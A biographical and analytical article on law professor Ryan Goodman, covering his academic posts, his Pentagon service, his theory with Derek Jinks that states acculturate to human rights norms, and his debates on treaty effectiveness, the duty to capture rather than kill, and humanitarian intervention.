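# Ryan Goodman: law professor, former Pentagon lawyer and co-founder of Just Security

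## Who is Ryan Goodman, and what posts has he held?

Ryan Goodman is an American law professor who writes about human rights, the law of war and US national security. He holds the Anne and Joel Ehrenkranz chair at New York University School of Law, where he has taught since 2009, and he helps direct the school's Reiss Center on Law and Security. He is co-editor-in-chief of Just Security, an online forum on law and national security that he and the law professor Steve Vladeck started in 2013. In 2015–16 he worked at the Pentagon as an adviser to the Defense Department's chief legal officer.

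Much of his current work is public commentary. In late August 2026, Miller (2026) announced for the Reiss Center, in *Faculty Co-Director Ryan Goodman joins CNN’s Outfront*, that Goodman had gone on television to explain a Supreme Court ruling on mail-in ballots. Eight days later, he hosted the Just Security podcast episode *Has the United States Violated the Law of Armed Conflict*, in which Dannenbaum, Donovan and colleagues (2026) discussed the American conduct of the war against Iran. Unlike the Iran discussion, the ballot case falls outside the field he trained in and reflects a wider shift. His current Just Security biography, *Ryan Goodman*, lists democracy and the rule of law first among his areas of expertise. An earlier version of Just Security's *Ryan Goodman* began the list with national security law and included neither.

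His scholarship deals mainly with international human rights law and the law of armed conflict. International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules on how states must treat the people under their power. Customary rules bind states without a treaty because states follow them and accept that they must. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, sets out who and what fighters may attack in war and how they must treat captives and civilians. Human rights law applies when police jail a critic in peacetime, for example. If an army captures enemy soldiers, the law of armed conflict has detailed rules for their treatment, but governments and scholars disagree about how much of human rights law applies alongside it.

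Goodman has also argued about both in amicus briefs, written arguments that people who are not parties to a case submit to the court, often to supply expertise that the parties lack.

### Education and early work

Goodman spent his early childhood in South Africa under apartheid. In *Introducing Ryan Goodman*, a 2009 profile in NYU's *Law School Magazine*, he traced his interest in human rights to what he saw there. He was six when the Soweto uprising began in June 1976, and he remembered tanks in the streets.

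He went to the University of Texas at Austin on a debate scholarship, came second in the national championship, and graduated in 1993 with a BA in government and philosophy. Then he took a job with a grassroots development organization in India. According to the magazine, he realized there that he lacked the skills to bring about social change, and he enrolled at Yale to get them.

According to Harvard Law School, Goodman received his JD, the standard American law degree, in 1999 and his PhD in sociology in 2001. Sociology is probably a less common field to combine with law than economics or political science. His later writing drew heavily on it. *Socializing States*, his 2013 book with the law professor Derek Jinks, uses sociological research to explain how international law influences governments. In law school he won three prizes for best paper and was an articles editor of the *Yale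 Law Journal*, one of the students who choose which scholarly articles the journal publishes.

After law school, Goodman clerked for Stephen Reinhardt, a prominent liberal judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states. Clerks, mostly recent graduates, research cases and help draft a judge's opinions, usually for a year. The clerkship must have fallen between his JD in 1999 and his arrival at Harvard in 2002.

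When NYU Law announced his appointment in 2009, it also listed earlier work at the State Department, at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and at nongovernmental organizations in India, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand and the United States. The tribunal, a United Nations court in The Hague, applied the law of armed conflict in trying people for crimes in the Balkan wars of the 1990s. Goodman interned there as a student, and during those years he also did advocacy work in India and South Africa. NYU gave no date or job title for his time at the State Department.

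### Harvard, 2002–09

Harvard Law School hired Goodman in 2002 as its J. Sinclair Armstrong Assistant Professor of International, Foreign, and Comparative Law. In 2006, he received tenure and became the first Rita E. Hauser Professor of Human Rights and Humanitarian Law. He held that post until he left Harvard in 2009.

The Hauser post is an endowed chair. Donors give a university a large sum, the university invests it, and the income helps pay for a professorship, usually under a name the donors chose. A chair brings prestige and sometimes a research budget, but the holder teaches and writes much as other professors do. Gustave and Rita Hauser, both graduates of the law school, endowed this one in 2006. Rita Hauser, an international lawyer, sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board from 2001 to 2004.

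Goodman gave a lecture to mark the appointment in April 2007. Harvard Law School reported that the dean, Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, introduced him as "the premier scholar of his generation" in public international law, human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Deans often give such praise at these events. The school's decision to give a man in his mid-thirties a new chair in the subject is better evidence of what his colleagues thought of him.

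From 2006 he also directed Harvard's Human Rights Program. He built links between the law school and the university's Kennedy School of Government, and he asked a student, Andrew Woods, to teach a workshop with him as an equal, when most professors would have wanted a teaching assistant. Woods later edited a book with Goodman and Jinks. By 2009 Goodman had published about twenty articles and books, half of them with co-authors.

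His two best-known amicus briefs date from these years. One was for *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law against gay sex. The other was for *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the Court rejected the military commissions that President George W. Bush had set up to try detainees. According to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Ryan Goodman*, the Court relied on his brief in both cases. This may overstate his influence, since universities tend to exaggerate their professors' effect on judges and a court can agree with a brief without relying on it.

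### New York University

Goodman moved to NYU in the fall of 2009 and took up the Ehrenkranz chair, which he still holds. He told its magazine that the depth of the school's international law faculty had drawn him. He joined a colleague from that faculty, the human rights scholar Philip Alston, in leading the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. By 2010 he was teaching a course on international human rights, a colloquium, and a research seminar that also covered humanitarian law. The center's undated page, *Ryan Goodman*, still lists him as a faculty director, but his current Just Security biography omits the post, so he may have given it up.

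In 2009, NYU also made him an "associated" member of its sociology department and an "affiliated" member of its politics department. Such appointments usually let a professor teach and advise students in a second department while keeping their main post. Goodman planned to cross-list his law courses so that sociology and political science students could take them through their own departments.

NYU's *Ryan Goodman* now lists him as Professor of Politics and Professor of Sociology, alongside his law chair. The Reiss Center's older biography uses the "associated" and "affiliated" wording instead. That biography also uses the name the center adopted in 2018, so his titles probably changed after that year. He is still primarily a law professor, but the sociology title is more informative than the politics one because his doctorate is in sociology and much of his theory comes from that field.

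### The Reiss Center on Law and Security

NYU founded the Center on Law and Security in 2003, and its early research grew out of the September 11 attacks. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Mission* describes a non-partisan research institute that studies how national security law and strategy affect each other. The center holds public conferences, brings officials and scholars together at private roundtables, offers fellowships to outside experts and runs programs for NYU law students. Its publications include a project on the reports that presidents send to Congress under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into hostilities, and a collection on improving the Defense Department's manual on the law of war.

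According to NYU Law's *Supporter Spotlight*, the school gave the center its present name in October 2018, once the family of Richard and Bonnie Reiss, both 1969 law graduates, had endowed it with a new gift. The guests at a conference marking the occasion on October 22 give a fair idea of the center's circle. Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, who had served under President Obama and later held two of the top security jobs under President Biden, shared a panel with John Bellinger, a lawyer from the George W. Bush White House. Sullivan and Haines criticized President Trump's approach to international agreements. Bellinger told them not to be nostalgic for the old order and found more than a kernel of truth in many of Trump's complaints.

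Goodman most likely became a co-director of the Reiss Center on Law and Security as part of the same relaunch. The center's *Big News from Our Center* announced additional faculty co-directors, and in November 2018 NYU Law's *At a Reiss Center on Law and Security conference* said Goodman "will serve as a faculty director" with the law school's dean, Trevor Morrison, and three other professors. All five are still co-directors. The center's *Team* now also lists a sixth, the former federal prosecutor Andrew Weissmann, and a separate executive director, Rachel Goldbrenner.

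Just Security also moved into the center in 2018, on the understanding that it would stay editorially independent. Goodman is both a director of the center and an editor of Just Security.

### Advisory posts

Online biographies of Goodman often list advisory roles on a State Department committee, at the Naval War College and at the *American Journal of International Law*, but several of these biographies are years old. At least one of the roles has ended, a second almost certainly has, and it is unclear whether he still holds the State Department one.

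He joined the State Department's Advisory Committee on International Law in 2010. According to NYU Law's *Ryan Goodman joins Department of State Advisory Committee on International Law* (2010), its members were professors, practitioners and policymakers who advised Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and the department's chief lawyer, Legal Adviser Harold Koh. Every former legal adviser belonged automatically, and the sitting one could appoint up to twenty more members. That limit had risen to thirty by the time of the State Department's *Notice of Renewal of the Advisory Committee on International Law Charter* (2024). The committee only gives advice. Its value to a scholar is regular contact with the lawyers who write the government's legal positions.

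The committee still exists, and the State Department's *Advisory Committee on International Law* (2026) announced an open meeting for February 12, 2026. Goodman may no longer be a member, since his earlier Just Security biography included his membership and the current one omits it. But the omission is weak evidence that he has left, because the revision replaced the whole sentence on his memberships with a list of media appearances, from *60 Minutes* to the *Financial Times*. That seems to reflect a change in what he wants readers to know about him. The same revision removed his membership in the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, and his fellowship at the National Institute of Military Justice, and he may well still hold both.

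Goodman's role at the U.S. Naval War College was a seat on the board of advisers of *International Law Studies*, the college's law journal. The college's *Board of Advisors* lists twelve members, and he is not among them.

Goodman is certainly no longer on the board of editors of the *American Journal of International Law*, a leading journal in the field. He joined the board while he was at Harvard and was still on it in 2010, when he also sat on the board of *International Theory*. The Reiss Center's older biography lists him as a current member of the *American Journal* board, but the earlier Just Security biography already listed him as a former member. The journal's *Editors in Chief* and *Editorial Board* lists, which both include honorary as well as active editors, do not name him.

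## How does he think international law changes what states do?

A government that tortures prisoners after signing a treaty against torture has little to fear from the treaty. The United Nations committees that review governments' records can criticize but cannot punish, and other governments have no obvious way to retaliate. If a country breaks a trade deal by raising tariffs, its partners can raise theirs, but a government gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens in response to another government's abuses. So it is unclear why human rights treaties would change what governments do, and some scholars think they change very little.

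Goodman thinks international law can change what states do, partly because governments copy one another. He developed this argument over about a decade with Derek Jinks of the University of Texas. In a 2007 lecture on it, according to Harvard Law School, he complained that international lawyers were still asking whether norms affect states when they should be asking how.

He had already written about laws that officials rarely enforce. In "Beyond the Enforcement Principle", a 2001 article in the *California Law Review*, he drew on research in South Africa to argue that laws against sodomy did harm even where the police ignored them. The laws, he argued, encouraged ordinary people to look down on gay people and watch them, and gay people learned to watch themselves. In his work with Jinks, he similarly asks what effect a law can have on governments through social pressure when nobody is going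 to enforce it.

### Three mechanisms

*How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2004) distinguished three ways of influencing a state: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. *Socializing States* (2013), by the same pair, kept the scheme but replaced "coercion" with "material inducement", a better name because it covers rewards as well as punishments.

Material inducement attaches rewards or penalties to a policy. Suppose a donor threatens to cut off aid unless a government stops torturing prisoners. The government may stop without changing its view of torture, and if the aid ends, it has no reason to hold back.

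Persuasion changes officials' minds when they consider an argument on its merits and accept it because it fits what they already believe or value. A police minister who cares about solving crimes might read the evidence on false confessions and conclude that torture is a bad method. The minister would then want to stop it with or without the aid.

Acculturation, the authors' main interest, is the process by which states take on the beliefs and practices of the states around them. For example, a government might ban torture because the countries it regards as its peers have banned it, without its officials thinking hard about whether the ban is right, what it will cost, or how it will affect security. Their relation to the group influences them much more than the content of the rule.

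Some of the pressure comes from other governments, which praise states that conform, shame those that do not, and give or withhold status. The rest is cognitive, and people put it on themselves. Officials who think of their country as modern and liberal feel uncomfortable when it lacks something that other such countries have, and they can relieve the discomfort by adopting it. According to Goodman and Jinks, conformity is more likely the larger the group is, the more contact the state has with it, and the more the group matters to the state.

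Attributing discomfort to a state may seem odd, and Goodman and Jinks (2005) conceded in *International Law and State Socialization* that states themselves are not socialized. They wrote that a state's practice reflects pressures on particular people within it, but left open which people and under what conditions.

Acculturation may change beliefs, but often it does not, and then a government may adopt a rule without following it. Other governments can see that a country has ratified a treaty or put a bill of rights in its constitution more easily than they can see what happens in its police stations. A government that mainly wants approval can therefore get much of it from the formal step and skip retraining its police, which is expensive and which few outsiders would notice. Sociologists call this gap between form and practice "decoupling".

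Decoupling is a problem for human rights, but Goodman and Jinks also use it as evidence against persuasion. A government that had been persuaded would presumably change its practice too, so an empty commitment suggests that it committed for another reason. Decoupling is weaker evidence against material inducement, since a government might sign a treaty to please a donor and then ignore it. To rule that out, they look for cases in which states adopt a policy whether or not they depend on powerful countries, and whether or not those countries want it.

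### Should a human rights body admit a repressive state?

Whether a regional human rights organization should admit a government that jails journalists depends on which mechanism the organization is relying on to change that government's behavior.

If the organization relies on material inducement, it should probably make the government wait for membership, because it has the most leverage before it grants that reward. Once the government is in, the organization can threaten to expel it, but members are often reluctant to take such a drastic step.

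If states change through persuasion, it is harder to decide whether to let the government in. Officials cannot weigh arguments they never hear, which favors admission. But some governments join such bodies to block criticism, and a few such members can ruin the discussion for everyone else. Much depends on whether the applicant's officials are willing to listen.

Acculturation is a reason to admit states to an organization, usually early, because a government feels more pressure from a group that it belongs to and meets often. But members can also be a bad influence. If half of them jail journalists, the newcomer will learn that jailing journalists is normal, so the organization needs enough members with decent records to set the standard.

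The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, comes close to a real test. It has doubled its membership since 1989, mostly by admitting formerly communist countries. Balcerzak (2014), in a review of *Socializing States*, disputes the book's description of its admissions policy as restrictive. Candidates had to hold free elections, and the council later added other conditions, but it never examined their human rights records thoroughly. Balcerzak thinks most of the new members improved anyway, and that they joined because they wanted to belong to the same group as Western Europe.

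This fits acculturation, though Balcerzak probably goes too far when he says that material inducement was not decisive. Many of these governments also wanted to join the European Union, with its market and subsidies, and no country has joined without first belonging to the Council of Europe. Early admission also did not always work. Some members thought Russia's accession in 1996 was premature, and the council expelled Russia in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine.

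### Rules, monitoring and mixed motives

The same reasoning applies to how precisely a treaty should be worded. Anyone who wants to punish violations needs clear rules, or the accused government will argue that it did nothing wrong. A vaguer rule may suit acculturation better at first, because more governments will sign it and each signature adds to the impression that everyone accepts the norm. But governments can also easily adopt a vague rule and then ignore it.

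On monitoring, Balcerzak reports that the book rates publicizing the best practices of states that perform well as almost useless for material inducement, moderately effective for persuasion and highly effective for acculturation. It rates criticizing bad performers similarly. Binding decisions and sanctions are essential to material inducement but can be counterproductive for persuasion and acculturation.

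In a well-known model by the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, a combination of coercion, incentives, persuasion and help with building institutions moves a government through five stages, from repression to routinely obeying the rules. An organization might therefore want to use all of these methods at once. Goodman and Jinks took up the model in a chapter, *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, and asked in its subtitle whether the mechanisms are "complementary or contradictory".

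They think material inducement can interfere with the other two in several ways. A new program of sanctions may draw attention to how many governments break the rule, which makes breaking it seem normal. Payment can also weaken the social reward for good behavior. If a government frees prisoners in return for aid, other governments will give it less credit, and its own officials may conclude that they did it for the money.

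Penalties can have a similar effect. The book uses the phrase "a fine is a price", the title of a 2000 study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They persuaded some day-care centers in Israel to fine parents who picked up their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time, and they kept coming late after the centers dropped the fine. A government might likewise treat sanctions as the price of torture. But the comparison is only suggestive, because sanctions can be ruinous and the day-care fines were small. Goodman and Jinks treat the order in which an organization uses the mechanisms as a separate design question.

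### The evidence for imitation

Much of the evidence comes from sociologists who compare large groups of countries. They find that national constitutions have grown more alike, and that countries with very different problems have set up similar school systems and environmental ministries. If each government designed its institutions to suit local needs, rich and poor countries should have quite different ones.

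Votes for women are a good example. In 1997 Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan published a study of when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. They found that domestic conditions came to matter less to the timing over that century, and international influences more. Early on, women generally had to win the vote through long national campaigns. Later, new states often granted it at independence because by then it was standard practice.

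Goodman and Jinks also use work by the political scientist Beth Simmons, who found that governments are more likely to ratify human rights treaties when others in their region have done so. This could be acculturation, or governments could be calculating that being the last in their region to ratify might attract unwelcome attention. Simmons herself leans toward a strategic explanation. Goodman and Jinks partly answer this by counting a wish to avoid disapproval as acculturation, so long as the consequences are social and not material. But disapproval can lead to a loss of aid or trade, and then it is hard to tell acculturation from calculation.

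These studies give much stronger evidence that laws spread than that those laws improve people's lives. *Briefly Noted* (2015), a notice of the book in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, called it a powerful answer to skeptics and said it showed that treaties and norms matter. That seems fair for the adoption of laws, but whether the treaties reduce abuse is a separate question, which Goodman and Jinks had argued about since 2003.

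### The dispute with Oona Hathaway

The law professor Oona Hathaway had published one of the first large statistical studies of the subject, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). It compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. But once she allowed for other influences on a country's record, ratification was quite often associated with worse ratings. She suggested that some governments ratify to relieve pressure for real reform.

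Goodman and Jinks replied the next year in the *European Journal of International Law*. One objection was that the ratings depend on the abuses that outsiders discover. If a government ratifies a treaty and then lets in monitors, or if local activists become bolder, reports of torture may rise while torture itself stays the same or falls. They also objected to treating ratification as the moment a treaty takes effect. A government may reform its laws beforehand so that it can ratify, or take years afterward to put the treaty into practice, and a study built around the date of ratification can miss both.

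Hathaway defended her study in the same journal. The objections give good reasons to doubt that treaties make things worse, but they do not show that treaties make things better. The problem with the ratings affects studies that find improvement as well as those that find harm.

Later work has supported the point about measurement. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter over the decades, so that the same conduct earned a worse rating in 2000 than in 1980. After he corrected for this, respect for human rights appeared to have improved, and he later found that countries that ratified treaties tended to have better records. Chilton and Posner, using data that Fariss shared with them, countered that treaties may be getting credit for an improvement whose causes long predate them.

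### Do states imitate without thinking?

The *Duke Law Journal* invited responses to the 2004 article, and the most searching criticism came from José Alvarez, a Columbia law professor. In *Do States Socialize?*, Alvarez (2005) called the theory "pop psychology without people". He asked who was doing the imitating, and tested the idea against the historian Brian Simpson's study of Britain and the 1948 Genocide Convention.

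Britain had just helped defeat Nazi Germany, yet it nearly voted against the treaty and did not join until 1970. The Foreign Office worried about Britain's standing abroad. The Home Office, which was skilled at delaying, worried about having to extradite people to governments that were pursuing political enemies. One Jewish member of Parliament kept pressing the issue, and a new Labour government finally overcame the resistance. Alvarez attributed this history to bureaucracies, stubborn individuals and legal technicalities, all of which had little place in the theory. The officials also weighed costs and benefits throughout, and he doubted that they would have seen themselves as imitators.

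Goodman and Jinks found much in the same story that supported their view. In 1948 the chief British representative warned that a vote against the treaty would put Britain in a minority with South Africa and the Slavic states. An internal memorandum called the government's earlier position "dangerously near unsupportable". These officials were calculating, but they feared embarrassment and being associated with those states. Goodman and Jinks had meant only that officials give little thought to whether the norm is right or what material losses it will bring, not that they act without thinking.

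They seem to be right about the vote in 1948, and Alvarez about the two decades that followed. Fear of embarrassment got Britain to vote for the treaty, but Britain took more than twenty years to join. They replied that Britain was an unusual case, a powerful country that already accepted the ban on genocide and objected mainly to the procedures. This is a fair reason not to rely too much on one country, but it also makes the delay more worrying, since a government that disliked the ban itself could presumably hold out for longer.

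In a review of *Socializing States*, the law professor David Sloss (2014) cites a case that shows how hard it can be to trace a treaty's influence. In 1950 a California appeals court struck down a state law that kept Japanese immigrants from owning land, ruling that it violated the human rights provisions of the United Nations Charter. Two years later the state's supreme court rejected that reasoning but struck down the law anyway, under the US Constitution. The Charter may or may not have influenced the judges, and it would be hard to tell which from a statistical study.

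### Can an empty promise become a real one?

Alvarez's other main worry was that acculturation explains why governments sign treaties but not why they would then obey them. To end torture, a government has to retrain its police and set up independent oversight, and he suspected that it would do so only if someone persuaded or pressured it. Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, made the related argument that acculturation is halfway between coercion and persuasion, with a state only partly accepting the norm.

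Goodman and Jinks replied that an empty promise can still have effects. A treaty or a new constitutional right gives local activists standing and something to demand in court. People at home and abroad begin to expect the government to keep its word. Officials who keep praising a norm in public may even come to believe in it, because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and think another. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

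They also expect that governments will have to do more over time to win approval. When few countries have ratified a treaty, ratification earns a government some credit. As other governments learn that many who ratify do nothing, ratification earns less credit, and a government that wants the same approval has to pass a law, and eventually perhaps show that it has stopped the abuse. This is an attractive idea, but it depends on other governments continuing to care. If enough of them prefer low standards, governments could win approval by doing less.

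As evidence, Goodman and Jinks cited a 2005 study by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, which argued that even insincere ratifications eventually improved human rights by helping to build up the international system around them. They admitted having reservations about how the study measured abuse, which was consistent with their criticism of Hathaway.

Goodman and Jinks (2008) returned to the problem in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, an article in the *European Journal of International Law*. It addresses the objection that acculturation might make non-compliance permanent by letting governments collect approval for promises they never keep. The book gives the question a whole chapter and argues that some gaps between promise and practice are harmless or even useful. For example, a poor country might write a right to schooling into its constitution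 years before it can build enough schools. This defense works less well for torture, which a government can often reduce without much money.

In 2005 Goodman and Jinks thought that another twenty, thirty or forty years might be a reasonable time in which to build a lasting global culture of human rights. Twenty years had passed by 2025, and few human rights lawyers would say that such a culture exists. Goodman and Jinks can reply that votes for women and the end of colonial rule spread quickly once they were under way, and that habits formed through acculturation tend to last.

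They used the same two examples against another of Alvarez's charges, that a theory of conformity would make human rights look like a Western imposition. The imperial powers had hardly pushed for colonial independence, and powerful states have often followed weaker ones on human rights. Alvarez also found it strange to rely on conformity to spread rights meant to let people think for themselves. They replied that those rights include political dissent, which is true but does not quite remove the oddity.

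Researchers have since turned to experiments and natural experiments, partly because governments choose which treaties to join and monitors tend to look hardest at the worst offenders. These methods can show more reliably whether a treaty or a critical report changes what a government does. It is harder to tell acculturation from material inducement. A government that frees prisoners after a critical report may have acted out of shame or out of fear of losing aid, and its behavior could look the same either way.

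## What has he argued about the law of war, and what did he do at the Pentagon?

A government at war has powers it lacks in peacetime, such as killing enemy fighters and holding captives without trial until the fighting ends. For years Goodman accepted that the United States was at war with al Qaeda and argued about the limits on those powers. But when the Trump administration claimed in 2025 to be at war with drug cartels, he and two co-authors rejected the claim.

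### Hamdan v. Rumsfeld

In November 2001, militia forces in Afghanistan captured Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni, and handed him to the American military, which took him to Guantanamo Bay. Prosecutors later charged him with conspiracy and alleged that he had been Osama bin Laden's driver and bodyguard. President Bush had decided to try such prisoners before military commissions rather than courts-martial, the regular military courts. A commission could keep Hamdan out of parts of his trial and convict him on evidence he never saw.

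Whether the Geneva Conventions of 1949 allowed this depended first on whether they protected him. In *Brief for Respondents*, Clement, Keisler and colleagues argued for the government that they did not. Most of the rules cover wars between states that have joined the treaties, and al Qaeda is not a state. One provision, Common Article 3, sets minimum standards for a conflict "not of an international character", but the government thought the fight with al Qaeda was too international to qualify because it crossed so many borders.

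Goodman, Jinks and Slaughter (2006) supported Hamdan in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld, Amicus Brief*, which is labeled "Geneva - Applicability" on the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *No. 05-184*. Goodman later cited the brief as one in which he had argued that the United States and al Qaeda were in an armed conflict. That helped Hamdan, because the protections he wanted apply only in armed conflict. But making this argument also meant accepting that the military could use wartime powers against al Qaeda, which some human rights lawyers were unwilling to do.

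The Court ruled for Hamdan in June 2006 by five votes to three. Justice Stevens (2006), writing for the majority, relied partly on an American statute that required commissions to follow court-martial rules as far as practicable. The government had not shown why it could not follow them. Stevens also read "international" in the Conventions to mean "between nations". Because a fight with al Qaeda is not between nations, he held that Common Article 3 applied and entitled Hamdan to a "regularly constituted court", which the commission was not.

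The Law School Magazine wrote in 2009 that the Court "heavily relied" on Goodman's brief, but the opinion gives little support for this. Its discussion of the Geneva Conventions never cites the brief, though a footnote cites another, by Louis Henkin and other law professors, on whether prisoners can enforce the Conventions in court. Stevens also declined to decide whether the Conventions as a whole protected Hamdan, because he needed only Common Article 3, the subject of the New York City Bar Association's *Brief of the Association of the Bar*. Judges sometimes use arguments without citing them, so Goodman's brief may still have helped persuade the majority that the Conventions applied to al Qaeda at all.

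### Must soldiers capture when they can?

Suppose a platoon has cleared a town and finds an enemy fighter hiding at the bottom of a well. He has a handgun but no food or rope. The soldiers are in no hurry and could wait or try to talk him out, but their officer tells them to drop three grenades down the well.

The case comes from *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, which Goodman published in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2013. On the usual view, the officer has done nothing illegal, because soldiers may kill enemy fighters wherever they find them until the fighters surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Goodman argued that the law also forbids manifestly unnecessary killing. On his reading, soldiers may not kill an enemy if they can put him out of action just as easily by capturing or wounding him, without added danger to themselves.

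In *What Obama won't say about drones*, a newspaper commentary, Goodman (2013) also applied his argument to American drone strikes and said that the White House had the law wrong. Officials can prefer killing an enemy to capturing him for reasons unrelated to winning. The Obama administration had stopped sending prisoners to Guantanamo and had few other places to hold them, and one of its counterterrorism advisers told the journalist Daniel Klaidman that this was "always a back-of-the-mind thing". Goodman asked whether Yemen could have the CIA bomb a militant's house if local police could easily arrest him but the government wanted to avoid the political consequences of detaining him.

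The International Committee of the Red Cross had taken a similar position in 2009, and military lawyers attacked it. Hays Parks, a retired Marine colonel and former Pentagon lawyer, traced the idea to a single Red Cross official, Jean Pictet, and said that other experts had rejected it in the 1970s. Goodman spends much of his article arguing that Parks had the history wrong.

Goodman starts with the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed that the only legitimate object of war was to weaken the enemy's forces. They condemned weapons that needlessly worsened the suffering of disabled men or made their deaths inevitable. A century later, as governments prepared to update the Geneva Conventions, several official documents went further. A 1971 Red Cross report said soldiers should prefer capturing to wounding and wounding to killing. In 1973 a group of experts, most of them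 from governments, put the same idea in a joint report, in a sentence that Parks had attributed to Pictet.

At a diplomatic meeting in 1974 Hans Blix, then head of the Swedish delegation, argued for using the less injurious of two equally effective means, and Switzerland agreed. Later that year Pictet made his own case at a conference in Lucerne. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven objected that a soldier could not carry a different weapon for every occasion, like a golfer with a bag of clubs. The critics often cite this objection as the end of the idea. But Kalshoven also wrote that Pictet's argument carried "full weight" if he meant it for the commanders who choose the weapons.

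In 1977 governments adopted Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 35 prohibits weapons "and methods of warfare" that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Goodman reads this as covering unnecessary killing.

This history makes it hard to dismiss the idea as one man's eccentricity. It is weaker evidence that states agreed to be bound by it, because most of these discussions were about which weapons to ban. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller made this point in *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013), published on Opinio Juris. One of Goodman's authorities, Henri Meyrowitz, had condemned unnecessary deaths, but Heller pointed out that he meant deaths from weapons that left victims bound to die of their wounds after the battle, not the shooting of someone whom soldiers could have captured. In *Guest Post* (2013),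 Goodman in turn accused Heller of "extravagant claims", including that no scholar read Article 35 as Goodman did.

The word "methods" is probably Goodman's best reply, since a choice to kill can be a method and not a weapon. But he admits that the Protocol does not expressly contain his rule. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, so he needs customary law to bind American forces, and custom requires states to act from a sense of legal duty. Armies often do capture people they could kill. At the Red Cross's own meetings, no expert claimed that a commander should kill unarmed enemies who could clearly be captured without undue risk. But *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill* (2013) called Goodman's argument a "dangerous conflation of law and policy". Armies may take prisoners because they are useful or because killing looks bad, rather than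 out of legal duty. Goodman correctly replies that his critics have not found states claiming a right to kill needlessly either, but states seldom claim a right to do something so unattractive.

### Schmitt's reply

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the Naval War College, answered in the same issue of the journal. In *Wound, capture, or kill*, Schmitt (2013) denied that soldiers have a general legal duty to minimize harm to enemy fighters or to capture them when possible. But he accepted that a fighter might be so completely under enemy control that he was, in effect, already captured. Soldiers may not attack someone in that position.

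The two men therefore nearly agree about the case of the well. Goodman wrote a rejoinder to Schmitt for the same issue, and his original article had already offered a second argument, based on Article 41 of the Protocol rather than Article 35. Article 41 protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". The equivalent treaty of 1929 protected soldiers whom the enemy had captured, and the 1949 treaty protected those who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy. Goodman argues that governments widened the wording each time, and that by 1977 it covered fighters who were helpless but whom nobody had yet seized. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol supports his reading, because it treats a defenseless enemy as out of the fight even if he has not laid down his arms.

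The man in the well still has his handgun and could shoot anyone who leans over the edge, so "defenseless" is an awkward description. But he cannot get out, and the platoon can stay away from the edge until he is hungry enough to give up, so he seems to be in the platoon's power. If he starts shooting, he loses the protection of Article 41, which covers only people who abstain from hostile acts.

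Goodman and Schmitt disagree more sharply about another of Goodman's examples. Officials planning an operation some weeks ahead conclude that capturing the target would be militarily easier than killing him, but decide to kill him because holding him would cause diplomatic trouble. He is not in anyone's power, so Article 41 does not protect him. Only Goodman's broader rule, which has the weaker legal case, would make the plan illegal. In *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) agree that the right to kill ends once a fighter is out of combat, but say that until then soldiers may use lethal force as a first resort. Goodman acknowledged on the website Lawfare that Parks and Schmitt represented the dominant view.

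He also left much of his rule open. The Red Cross would not ask soldiers to take any extra risk to spare an enemy. Israel's High Court, in a 2006 judgment on targeted killing, treated danger to soldiers as one factor to weigh and said they should always consider arrest. Goodman allowed for either approach. He accepted that the duty might fall only on commanders, and that breaking it might not be a war crime. These limits make the rule easier for armies to accept, but it would have little effect on a soldier in a firefight.

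### Humanitarian reasons for war

"Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War", which Goodman published in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2006, is about when a state may go to war rather than how it must fight. Most lawyers think the United Nations Charter forbids a state to invade another to stop a massacre unless the Security Council approves. Many want to keep that rule because they fear that aggressors would use rescue as an excuse. Goodman argued that letting states use the excuse might lead to fewer wars of aggression. An aggressor can already claim self-defense or revive an old border dispute, and such claims can stir up the public and make it hard to back down. A leader who claims to be saving lives gives voters and other governments a standard to judge the war by, and may have to settle if the other side stops the abuse. This resembles Goodman's argument with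 Jinks that insincere treaty promises can come to bind the governments that make them. His argument about pretexts is clever but hard to test, because it depends on wars that leaders might have started under a different rule.

### At the Pentagon, 2015–16

NYU Law's *Ryan Goodman to serve in Department of Defense Office of General Counsel* (2015) announced on July 7 that Goodman would become special counsel to the department's General Counsel. He was to take leave from the faculty starting September 1 and work mainly on national security law and the law of armed conflict. He stopped working at Just Security while he was in government, and left the Pentagon in 2016.

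The General Counsel is the chief legal officer of the Department of Defense and ranks roughly with an assistant secretary. The office advises the Secretary of Defense and other senior civilians on matters ranging from contracts to military operations. As special counsel, Goodman advised the General Counsel and had no authority over the armed forces.

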